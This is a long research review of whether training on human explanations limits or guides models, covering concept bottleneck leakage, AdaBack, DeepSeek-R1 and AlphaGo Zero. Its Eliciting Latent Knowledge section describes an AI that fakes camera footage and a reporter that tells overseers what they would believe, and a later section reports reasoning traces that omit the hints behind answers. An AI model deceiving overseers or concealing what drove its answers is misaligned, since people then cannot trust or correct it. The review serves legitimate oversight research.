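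In the two-sign case, this works differently from a fixed list of concepts. Suppose the expert has explained one patient's illness by sign *a*. The rule for that patient must mention *a*, but the program can still learn a separate rule about *b* from the other patients. If it doesn't, the patients with only *b* remain unexplained, and the procedure shows them to the expert. The expert may be unable to explain their illness, but will at least have seen cases that *a* cannot account for.

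It also partly answers the worry about tacit knowledge. Možina argues that experts struggle to state general theories but can usually say why a particular patient died or why a particular bishop is badly placed. In a later position paper, *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, Možina (2018) adds that experts cannot supply everything relevant in advance and need to first see some of what the program has learned.

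Možina's thesis compares an existing rule-learning program, CN2, with a version that accepts experts' reasons. The new version did better in every experiment, in areas including welfare claims, infections in elderly patients and chess. There were too few experiments for a statistical test, because each one took an expert's time. Možina therefore also tried false reasons, found that they did not make the learned rules worse, and concluded that the new version cannot do worse than CN2. That conclusion goes further than the test allows, because the false reasons were random, unlike most mistakes an expert would make.

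### Fewer attempts

In reinforcement learning, successful attempts are the scarce resource. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, the model has an independent one-half chance of getting each step right, and a checker grades only the final answer. The chance of getting every step right is (1/2)²⁰, so the first success takes about a million attempts on average.

Now suppose someone has written out a solution. The trainer can show the model the first 19 steps and ask for the last, which the model finds in about two attempts. Once the model has learned that step, the trainer shows 18 steps and asks for the last two, and so on back to the beginning. Learning the whole solution takes about 20 × 2 = 40 attempts.

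This unrealistically assumes that one success is enough to learn a step for good and that the solution divides neatly into steps. But even if each step took a hundred successes, the total would be about 4,000 attempts, compared with a million before the first reward.

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* that human explanations can guide learning without capping it, and they built a training method called AdaBack on this idea. For each problem, AdaBack shows the model the first part of a written solution and lets it finish. If enough of the model's attempts succeed, AdaBack shows less of the solution next time, and if too few do, it shows more. It adjusts this amount separately for each problem, and the model eventually has to solve each one from the start.

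The first test of AdaBack used an artificial task with 16 linked steps. At each step the model wrote one bit of its choice, then a second bit that had to match a running calculation based on the input, the chosen bits and the previous result. A random answer in the right format had a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct. With 1,024 worked examples, supervised fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that learned only the format. With AdaBack, the same small language model learned the task in under 700 training rounds.

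The results on school mathematics are less clear-cut. The table shows the percentage of test problems that a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) solved after each kind of training.

| Training | Ordinary problems | Same problems in base 7 | Two problems joined together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 63.7 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 72.7 | 45.4 | 42.7 |
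| AdaBack | 73.3 | 43.9 | 49.2 |
| Imitation, then AdaBack | 70.7 | 49.9 | 42.2 |

Reinforcement learning alone made no progress on the joined problems, as the search argument predicts for long solutions. Worked solutions helped a great deal, whether the model imitated them or only continued from them. Imitating them before AdaBack helped in base 7 but hurt on the joined problems, and Amani and colleagues suggest that imitation may sometimes "restrict the search space too early". If they are right, how a trainer uses a human solution matters as much as whether there is one. The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on one comparison, and the same comparison in base 7 gave the opposite result.

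Other researchers had argued that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to favour solutions it could already find, not to solve new problems. If so, the original model should match the trained one when given many attempts at each problem. Amani and colleagues let their models make many attempts, and the AdaBack model kept a clear lead over one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This supports their claim that the method widens the range of problems a model can solve, but some of the extra range presumably came from the human solutions, which the models trained by reinforcement learning alone never saw.

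They also found that hints gave no benefit where ordinary reinforcement learning already solved nearly all the training problems within a few hundred rounds.

### Which part of the human trace survives

If later training can go beyond human reasoning traces, it should be able to correct their mistakes. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, tested this on financial reports. The task was to decide whether two figures in a company's documents refer to the same fact, such as the number of shares it held on a given date. Eight annotators wrote reasoning for 10,000 cases, and two financial experts checked it. A language model was trained on these traces and then, with reinforcement learning, on a larger set of questions that had answers but no reasoning.

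Reinforcement learning almost completely made up for both missing and incorrect traces. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model's F1 score on annual reports was 59.4 out of 100 with 10,000 traces and 49.1 with 1,000. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 83.2 and 82.3. When the researchers had another language model introduce errors into a quarter of the 1,000 traces, the score after reinforcement learning was 82.6.

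The model trained without traces did worse, at 77.1, although the paper gives two different figures for how many questions it trained on. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the procedure from the traces. In this task, people find each figure in the text, work out what it measures, match company names and dates, and then compare.

If only the procedure matters, a person should be able to write it down once and have a machine write the traces. The PARO method gives a large language model the list of steps and two human-written examples, and has it write reasoning for new cases without seeing the answers. With 1,000 of these traces, the final score was 83.6, compared with 83.2 with 10,000 human-written ones. On a second task, sorting bank transactions into 62 categories, 1,000 machine-written traces scored 87.9 and 1,000 human-written ones scored 87.2. These differences are too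 small to show that the machine's traces are better, but the results suggest that people can supply far less than they used to.

People still supplied the procedure. When Pang and colleagues left out the human steps and trained on the large model's own reasoning, the score on annual reports fell to 79.4. That reasoning was also wordier, which may explain part of the drop.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *R-Log*. Their model analyses log files, the records computer systems keep of their activity, to find faults and suggest repairs. They drew on earlier research, manuals and interviews with engineers at the Chinese company Huawei to put together 13 templates for reasoning about logs. One kind is for judging an entry by its overall meaning, and another is for working through a checklist of details such as error codes. A language model used the templates to write 2,632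 reasoning traces, which served as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

They then repeated the process without the templates, so the language model wrote the traces in its own way. The final model did worse on all five kinds of log analysis. Both versions went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded the answer and its format but not the reasoning. The initial human guidance therefore still affected the final model's performance.

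This is good evidence that human procedures are useful, but it counts slightly against the view that later training can move beyond them. In both studies, the model's initial way of reasoning had a lasting effect. It happened to be a good one, but if experts had taught a procedure that omitted some important sign, its effect might have lasted too.

### Can tasks with known answers show anything about discovery?

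One objection is that people already knew how to do all of these tasks, and none of the experiments shows a model discovering anything new to humanity. In the financial and log studies, people also supplied most of the correct answers, so a model that noticed something the experts had missed could have scored lower for it. Pang and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where one fixed procedure works for every case. They exclude planning and varied mathematics problems, where a solver has to find a new approach each time.

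To test whether explanations cap what a model can learn, researchers can take a problem they fully understand, leave something out of the explanations, and see whether the model finds it. Hase and Bansal's task did this to a small extent, because the model had to learn the counting for itself. A stronger test would omit the same important concept from every explanation but use labels that still depend on it.

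The experiments with faulty explanations do not cover the case where every expert overlooks sign *b*. Možina's false reasons were random, and three quarters of the traces in the corrupted financial set were still sound, so the models had plenty of good examples to offset the bad ones. If no expert mentions *b*, the explanations contain no good examples of reasoning about it, and the model has to learn about it from the labels or the rewards.

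How hard that is depends on how much of the new solution consists of familiar steps. In the 20-step problem, 19 steps might be standard, while the last needs an idea that no expert has had and that the model tries once in a thousand attempts. A model that has learned the standard steps from human solutions would find the answer in about a thousand attempts, while one that gets each of those steps right only half the time would need about 500 million. In this case the explanations make the discovery far more likely, even though none of them contains the new idea.

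If the new solution has nothing in common with the human one, the loss of exploration that DeepSeek worried about compounds with every step. Suppose imitating people lowers the chance of taking each unfamiliar step from 50 percent to 40 percent. The expected number of attempts needed to find a 20-step solution then rises from about 1 million to about 91 million.

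## The view that explanations shape what a model says more than what it learns

Explanations may mostly affect the reasons a model outputs, whereas both views so far assume that they affect how it solves problems, either by confining its search or by guiding it. A network can learn from the correct answers what the explanations leave out and still output the experts' reasons.

In the two-sign case, this happens in the model with separate outputs for the diagnosis and the reason. It can also happen in a concept bottleneck, which is more surprising because the bottleneck is designed to prevent it.

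### How a concept score can carry a second sign

The two-sign case shows how leakage, the extra information in concept scores, can get through a bottleneck. Suppose the model has one concept score, for *a*, which can take any value from 0 to 1.

| Signs in the scan | Score for *a* | Reading at a threshold of 0.5 | Diagnosis at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | "*a* absent" | healthy |
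| *b* only | 0.2 | "*a* absent" | disease |
| *a*, with or without *b* | 1 | "*a* present" | disease |

A radiologist who counts any score above 0.5 as "present" will be right about *a* for every patient. The next layer uses a threshold of 0.1 instead and gets every diagnosis right, although *a* alone is only enough to get 75 percent of them right.

Correcting the score reveals the leak. If a patient has only *b*, the true value for *a* is 0, so a radiologist might change the 0.2 to 0. The correction is accurate, but it wrongly changes the diagnosis from "disease" to "healthy". If she corrects every patient's score this way, the model's accuracy falls from 100 percent to 75 percent.

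Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this with mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

leakage = [I(score; answer) − I(true concept; answer)] / H(answer),

or zero if the result is negative. H(answer) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the concept. In the two-sign case this is 0.81 bits. The true value of *a* removes 0.31 bits of it and the leaky score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.5 / 0.81, or 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

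Leakage can occur even when the list of concepts is complete. Parisini and colleagues trained bottlenecks on a task with the same rule as the two-sign case, but gave them labels for both concepts. One model predicted the concepts about as accurately as a model built to prevent leakage, but its scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the answer.

In another test, on artificial images of shapes, two models got nearly every concept and answer right. The researchers then replaced the concept scores with the true values. One model did as well as a final layer trained on true concepts, while the other did 67 percentage points worse. The accuracy of the models' concepts had not revealed this difference. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found a similar problem in bottlenecks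 whose concept labels came from other AI models. These bottlenecks often predicted the right answer from poor concepts, and the accuracy of the concepts was not a strong guide to their quality.

### Remedies that did not stop the leak

Leakage can persist even when the concept scores are trained before the task is introduced. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with images of handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. A network first learned to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network was then trained to classify each digit as odd or even from those two scores alone. The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and gave no help with the task. The second network should have been right half the time, but was right 69 percent of the time.

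Their explanation is that a graded score depends on where an image lies relative to the network's boundary for the concept. The score therefore varies with the digit's general appearance, even when the yes-or-no reading never changes.

Another remedy is to add an unlabelled score for the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues made up a task with three independent concepts, where the answer is yes if at least two are true, and labelled only two of them. When the two labelled concepts agree, they settle the answer. Otherwise, yes and no are equally likely, so these two concepts again allow at most 75 percent accuracy. A bottleneck with scores for only those two got more than 90 percent right. The researchers then added a third, unlabelled score to capture the missing concept, but it didn't do so reliably, and the two labelled scores still carried information about that concept.

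They also tried concept whitening, which removes correlations between the scores. But uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other, and after whitening they could still predict each of three digit concepts from any part of the model's concept representation.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the two-sign case, because 0.2 would become 0. With a longer list of concepts, even rounded scores can carry a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the concepts with random yes-or-no divisions of the images, which meant nothing to a person. A network could tell odd digits from even ones 56 percent of the time using one such division, and 78 percent of the time using 100. By Parisini and colleagues' definition this isn't leakage, since the true labels carry the same information. But it shows that the next layer can extract a lot of information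 that is unrelated to what the concepts' names mean.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to training that rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalize it for carrying other information. In principle, the part of the network reserved for one concept could encode the whole input and still satisfy this objective. They propose adding a penalty that pulls this part towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. In the two-sign case, the penalty would push the scores 0 and 0.2 together. The score would then represent only the concept it is named for, and accuracy would return to 75 percent.

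### Whether to remove the leak

That loss of accuracy is the main reason some researchers now defend leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a bottleneck with no leakage will usually be too inaccurate to use. On the bird-species task that Koh and colleagues used, with the list cut to 22 concepts, a bottleneck designed to prevent leakage was 47.6 percent accurate, compared with 73.3 percent for a model with 500 additional unlabelled activations.

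Espinosa Zarlenga wants the extra information to stay where corrections will not disturb it, and calls this benign leakage. The training method inserts the true concept values into the model and penalises any errors it still makes. In the two-sign case, a model with a side channel would have to answer "disease" for a patient with only *b* even after someone had set the score for *a* to 0, which it could do only by carrying *b* somewhere else. With enough weight on the penalty, several leaky models that had previously not responded to corrections became more accurate when corrected.

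A low leakage score doesn't show that a model relies on its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage in four designs, with one training run each. One design scored almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from the concepts, so its concepts didn't have to carry extra information about the answer.

Leakage may even help discovery. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that if graded scores predict the answer much better than yes-or-no concepts do, the experts' list is probably missing something. Such a gap would give the experts in the two-sign case a reason to look for *b*, though it would not tell them what *b* is.

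### Training a model to report what it represents

If a model represents something that its explanations leave out, one could train the model to answer questions about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this might not work. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents but does not output. The paper's example is a diamond in a vault with a camera and many machines for stopping thieves.

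An AI system operates the machines. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera's view and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then searches for a plan whose predicted video people would approve of. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture of it. The video would look fine, but the predictor could only have predicted it by taking the tampering into account, so its internal calculations must reflect the tampering somehow.

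The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases, where people can be confident about what happened. Christiano and colleagues say this training could produce either a direct translator, which converts the predictor's information about the room into an answer, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

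| What happens | What the camera shows | Human-checked answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | empty stand | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | diamond | not in the training data | no | yes |

The training data cover only the cases in the top two rows, where both reporters are always right, so training does not distinguish between them. If the checkers are sometimes fooled, the wrong reporter, the human simulator, fits the data better. For example, if a faked picture tricks the checkers in 2 of every 100 training cases, the direct translator matches 98 percent of their answers and the human simulator matches all of them.

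A million more videos would not help, because they would only add cases like those in the top two rows. Each label records what a person concluded from the evidence, and the human simulator calculates that same conclusion. Only a case where people would be wrong but the label is right would distinguish the two reporters, and people who label from the video cannot provide one.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get such cases. In one, a person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then supply the true answer. This would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But suppose people know of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software and the operator exploits one. A reporter that checks for all 100, as a very thorough person might, would match the operator's answer. It would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands.

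AI assistants could help people label harder cases by teaching them more about the world. This fails if a network can acquire knowledge from data more easily than people and their assistants can understand it, because some of the network's knowledge would then always be out of reach. People might try to adopt the network's own model of the world, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and then they could not use it to say whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data are not enough, and that training also needs something that favours the direct translator when both reporters give the same answers.

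This argument shows what could go wrong in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they think the direct translator is a plausible outcome because the predictor has already inferred what is going on. So the argument gives no estimate of how often real models behave like the human simulator.

It also concerns questions that people understand. The problem is harder for discovery, because experts who have never heard of *b* can't ask whether it is present. They could ask, "Does anything other than *a* in this scan indicate illness?", but they would label every case "no". Training on those labels would penalise the right answer for every patient with *b*. Verbalizers, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, have the same problem wherever people have to supply or check the descriptions.

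### How often stated reasoning leaves out the cause

Researchers have tried to measure how often the reasoning traces of language models omit what drove the answer. They usually can't tell what an answer depended on, so they introduce a known influence and check whether it appears in the trace.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered every question once without a hint, and again with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as the cause and had another language model judge whether the model's reasoning trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

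Models acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7 percent of 10,276 such cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for one model to 89.9 percent for another, with no clear relationship to model size. It also depended on the hint. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5 percent.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young also used a looser method, which first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of language models, and it gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent. For the professor hint, the looser method gave 97.3 percent and the other gave 53.9. A trace that mentions the professor and then argues for the same answer on other grounds could easily count as an acknowledgement under only one of the methods. Some of the switches may also have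 been unrelated to the hint, since small changes in a prompt can change a model's answer.

Models omit much more when going from the trace to the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search of 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer.

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| trace and final answer | 32.4% |
| trace only | 55.4% |
| final answer only | 0.5% |
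| neither | 11.8% |

Young found a similar gap and suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that final answers are short. Young's prompt asked the models to select one option, which doesn't require describing how they chose it. Still, a user who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the assumption behind such tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to use a relevant fact. A trace that states the fact would then describe part of what the answer depended on, but it would be incomplete because the model would not have used the fact without the hint.

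These measurements support the view that a model's stated reasons can differ from what drives its answers. They don't show that training on human explanations causes the difference, because nobody compared the same model with and without such training. A planted hint is easy to put into words, unlike a sign that has no name. If models often omit such hints, there is little reason to expect their stated reasoning to reveal a concept that people lack.

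### Whether explanations also change the processing

One objection to this view is that training on explanations changes a network's parameters, so it could change how the network reaches its answers as well as how it describes them. Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray networks represented the radiologists' signs more accurately after training on them, but a network can represent a sign without using it. Training on written reflections has also changed how language models behave, though a change in behaviour does not by itself show which internal steps changed.

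Espinosa Zarlenga's bird models come closer to showing that human concepts affect what a model uses. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five activations with the most weight in the final layer. The leaky model had 522 activations to choose from. When its training included the penalty for errors after corrections, its top five shared 4.3 entries on average with those of the bottleneck designed to prevent leakage. Without the penalty, they shared only 2.0. (Two of the leak-free bottlenecks, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5.)

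In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network that had no training objective for predicting concepts and inserted the true concept values into 22 of its neurons during training. The neurons came to track the concepts by themselves. The matching neuron had a higher value for a bird with a given concept than for a bird without it about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

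Human concepts can therefore reorganise a network without limiting it to those concepts. The leaky and leak-free models gave the most weight to nearly the same concepts, but the leaky model was much more accurate, so it must also have used information outside the list. However, this training inserts concept values directly into the network, and training a model to imitate a written explanation may have a weaker effect or none.

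A direct test would train three copies of the same network on the same scans and correct diagnoses. The first would get no explanations, and the second would get the experts' explanations, which mention only *a*. The third would get those explanations shuffled among the patients, to check whether an extra output alone makes a difference. The researchers would then erase *b* from the scans of patients who show only *b*.

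A model that uses *b* should change its diagnosis from "disease" to "healthy". If the copy with the experts' explanations does this as often as the others, while giving "*a* absent" as its reason both times, the explanations have affected only the reasons it states. If it changes its diagnosis less often than both others, the explanations have made it rely less on *b*. Repeating the test by altering the activations that encode *b* instead of the scan would show whether the network still represents *b* but no longer uses it.

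For language models, *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to find where in a reasoning trace a hint takes effect. The researchers restart the model from different points in its reasoning, let it finish many times, and compare how often it reaches each answer. Running this test before and after a model trains on human traces would help show whether the training changed what the model learned or mostly what it says. If the hint shifts the answers as much as before, and at the same points, while the written reasons read more like a person's, the training has mostly changed the wording.

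## What happens when the human examples are removed

If human examples hold a learner back, a model trained without them should end up stronger. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested this with the board game Go in 2017, and DeepSeek ran a similar test with language models in 2025. The Go comparison is cleaner because a Go program can start with no human data, while a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before reward training begins.

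### Go with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. The first versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to predict human experts' moves from records of their games, then improved by playing against themselves. During a match, AlphaGo used what it had learned to guide a search through possible continuations. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

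A game record shows which move an expert chose but not why, so the learner has to find its own basis for predicting the move. Go therefore tests whether copying people's answers limits a learner, but it provides only indirect evidence about whether their stated reasons do. The early AlphaGo programs also received some human concepts more directly, as handcrafted features computed from the board.

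Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, took out both the games and the features. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, saw only the stones, started with random moves, and learned in a loop:

1. A network takes in the position and outputs a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of who will win.
2. A search uses these outputs to explore 1,600 continuations, then gives each move a new probability π, which is higher for moves the search visited more often.
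3. The program chooses its move from these new probabilities and plays on until the game has a winner, recorded as *z* = +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − sum over moves of π × log *p* + a small penalty on large parameters.

The middle term is the imitation score from supervised fine-tuning with its sign reversed, so AlphaGo Zero is also an imitator. The network learns to copy the search, which usually picks much stronger moves than the network would alone. The argument that imitation caps a learner at its teacher's level still holds at each step, but here the teacher is the search, which improves as the network does.

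After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The score is weak evidence about the effect of removing human games, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the redesign by training old and new designs on the same data. Each of the two main changes added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75 percent chance of winning. A lead of 1,200 points would win about 999 games in 1,000.

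They also trained a network of the new design to predict the moves in human games, without any self-play. It was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54.3 percent right, compared with 49.0 percent for AlphaGo Zero after three days and 51.3 percent for a larger version after 40 days. (According to the paper's text, the human-trained network also better predicted who won professional games, but the paper's table of errors shows the opposite.) The network that best predicted human moves was therefore not the best player, as we would expect from the imitation argument for a model that only imitates.

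It is harder to tell whether human games still limit a program once it has moved on to self-play. The closest test is AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design, search and reinforcement learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began by learning from human games.

| Program | Began with human games | Handcrafted features | New network design | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 version | yes | yes | no | 3,144 |
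| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee | yes | yes | no | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | yes | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | no | no | yes | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master, close to the 87 percent expected from their ratings. Some of its advantage may come from training without human games. But Master also used the handcrafted features, and it judged positions partly by playing fast, crude games to the end, which AlphaGo Zero did not do. The two programs may also have trained for different lengths of time. The gap of about 330 rating points is therefore a rough upper limit on the harm from human games, and the comparison does not show that they caused any harm.

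Human games may have held Master back, but they did not confine it to human strength, since it had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo had also started with human games, yet in its second game against Lee it played move 37, which surprised professional commentators and became the standard example of machine creativity in Go. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the self-taught program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But they also wrote that its new moves "echoed and surpassed" the novel techniques of its predecessors, so the constraint on those earlier programs cannot have been very tight.

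### Corner patterns found and dropped

Joseki are standard sequences of corner moves in Go, refined by professionals over a long time, that reflect their agreement about what both sides should play. AlphaGo Zero was given none of them. Silver and colleagues searched its practice games for five joseki that are common in professional play, and all five appeared during the first three days of training.

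AlphaGo Zero dropped some corner sequences as it trained. After 10 hours, the sequence it played most often was a weak one. After 47 hours, its most frequent sequence was a joseki that professionals also use, in which a player invades the corner at the point on the third line from each edge. The program later switched to a variation of that invasion that people had not known.

Human knowledge of a domain can include both patterns that follow from the game itself, which a learner with no teacher also finds, and conventions that reflect where people happened to stop looking. During training, AlphaGo Zero found the human joseki (a standard corner sequence) before it found the new variation, which suggests that learning the human version first need not have prevented the discovery.

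AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. Human beginners learn early about ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board until one side captures the other's stones. The program mastered ladders much later than other important ideas. A person can explain a ladder in a minute, so an explanation would probably have saved it a great deal of practice.

AlphaGo Zero still had some human help. Silver and colleagues list the rules of the game, the scoring system, a network design suited to a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. Just as important, a game of Go produces a winner even when both players move at random, so the program had results to learn from in its very first game. A language model that wrote random text would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it would have no successes to learn from.

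### Rewarding a language model only for results

DeepSeek avoided this problem by starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. To produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company gave it questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and rewarded it for answering correctly and for putting its reasoning and its answer between separate markers. Simple rules could check the answers by comparing a number with the known solution or running a program against test cases.

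Suppose all 16 of the model's attempts at a question have the right format, but only one has the right answer. DeepSeek's formula then gives the successful attempt an advantage of +3.9 and each of the others −0.26. If eight succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. Training therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one, which helps unusual methods spread as long as they appear at all.

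DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training, well above the average human competitor. On the hardest level of another set of mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from about 55 to about 90 percent. DeepSeek therefore showed that a language model can make large gains in mathematics without fine-tuning on worked solutions.

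The reasoning traces also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, then spiked after about 8,000 of the 10,400 steps. DeepSeek's explanation is that solutions written by people often leave out the reflecting and checking that went into them, so a model trained to copy them would not learn to do either. This is another instance of the tacit knowledge problem, and it could plausibly make human solutions poor training data.

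But counting words cannot show what the model was doing. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, pointed out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that the reward applies to every token of a successful attempt, including detours and dead ends. So training could reinforce "wait" simply because it often occurs in long attempts that succeed.

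R1-Zero's results were also less dramatic than AlphaGo Zero's. It beat the average entrant in a school mathematics competition, which is a much smaller achievement than finding methods that the best mathematicians lack. The paper also compares both DeepSeek models with people on graduate-level science questions, where experts with doctorates and web access did better than R1.

### What the human-style traces changed

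R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built its released model, R1, in stages and published test results for each. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable traces, a step it called the cold start, and then applied reinforcement learning. Next, it fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from the previous stage, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

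| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first reinforcement learning | After second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Competitive programming (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
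| Following precise instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek applied the cold start to the base model, not to R1-Zero, so the cold-start model's AIME score, 19 points below R1-Zero's, doesn't show that the cold start hurt performance. The base model had scored 15.6 percent at the start of R1-Zero's training, and a few thousand traces took it most of the way to R1-Zero's score before any reinforcement learning. This fits the view that examples are an efficient guide.

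The last column is more relevant to whether any limit lasts, and its results are mixed. The final R1 was slightly ahead of R1-Zero on the AIME and far ahead in programming. It was still more than nine points behind on the Chinese olympiad and more than four behind on the science questions. If readable traces permanently narrowed the model's reasoning, it is hard to see why it would fall behind in one mathematics competition and not the other.

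Other differences could explain the gaps. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 hours of processor time and training R1 about 41,000, so R1 may have had less practice. R1 also had to learn writing, general conversation and safe behaviour, any of which might interfere with solving olympiad problems. Its programming gains are similarly ambiguous, because the later stages included extra programming data.

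A deeper limitation of the comparison is that very little of the reasoning in the cold start came from people. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational, first-person style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. People mostly supplied the style. None of these checkpoints isolates the effect of learning from solutions that people had worked out, so they cannot show what the paper claims to demonstrate, that fine-tuning on human solutions may impede exploration.

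DeepSeek's work on R1 gives some evidence on the narrower question of whether a model performs worse when it has to reason in a form that people can read. During R1's training, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning trace that were in the intended language. It also trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without this reward. Without the reward, the smaller model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept its traces in one language, left mathematics scores about the same, and slightly lowered programming scores. Keeping to a single language is a mild restriction, however, and requiring a model to use only established mathematical concepts might reduce its performance much more.

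### What the base model had already read

R1-Zero was trained "without human examples" in a much weaker sense than AlphaGo Zero was. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and electronic books, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text contained many reasoning traces, and that they enabled the model to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of those models' habits.

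R1-Zero therefore shows that a developer can skip fine-tuning on worked solutions, but not what a model would find if its training data had contained no human reasoning. Kambhampati adds that the base model's attempts already included some right answers, and that training taught it to put those answers first.

If this is all that happens, the human text still limits what the models can discover, even after the human solutions are removed. Much recent research on these models is about whether reinforcement learning can do more.

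### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In 2025, Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning gives language models reasoning capacity beyond that of the base model. Their work is among the best-known support for sharpening, the idea that training mostly makes a model favour solutions it could already find.

A common test, as with AdaBack, is to give both models many attempts at each problem and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 2 percent to 60 percent. With one attempt, the trained model is 30 times as likely to succeed. With 256 attempts, the base model succeeds 99.4 percent of the time, so the two models perform almost equally. Now suppose another problem needs an unusual method, which the base model tries 1 percent of the time and the trained model only once in 100,000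 attempts. Over 256 attempts, the base model has a 92 percent chance of solving it and the trained model about 0.3 percent. Sharpening can thus make a model better on average while reducing the range of problems it can solve.

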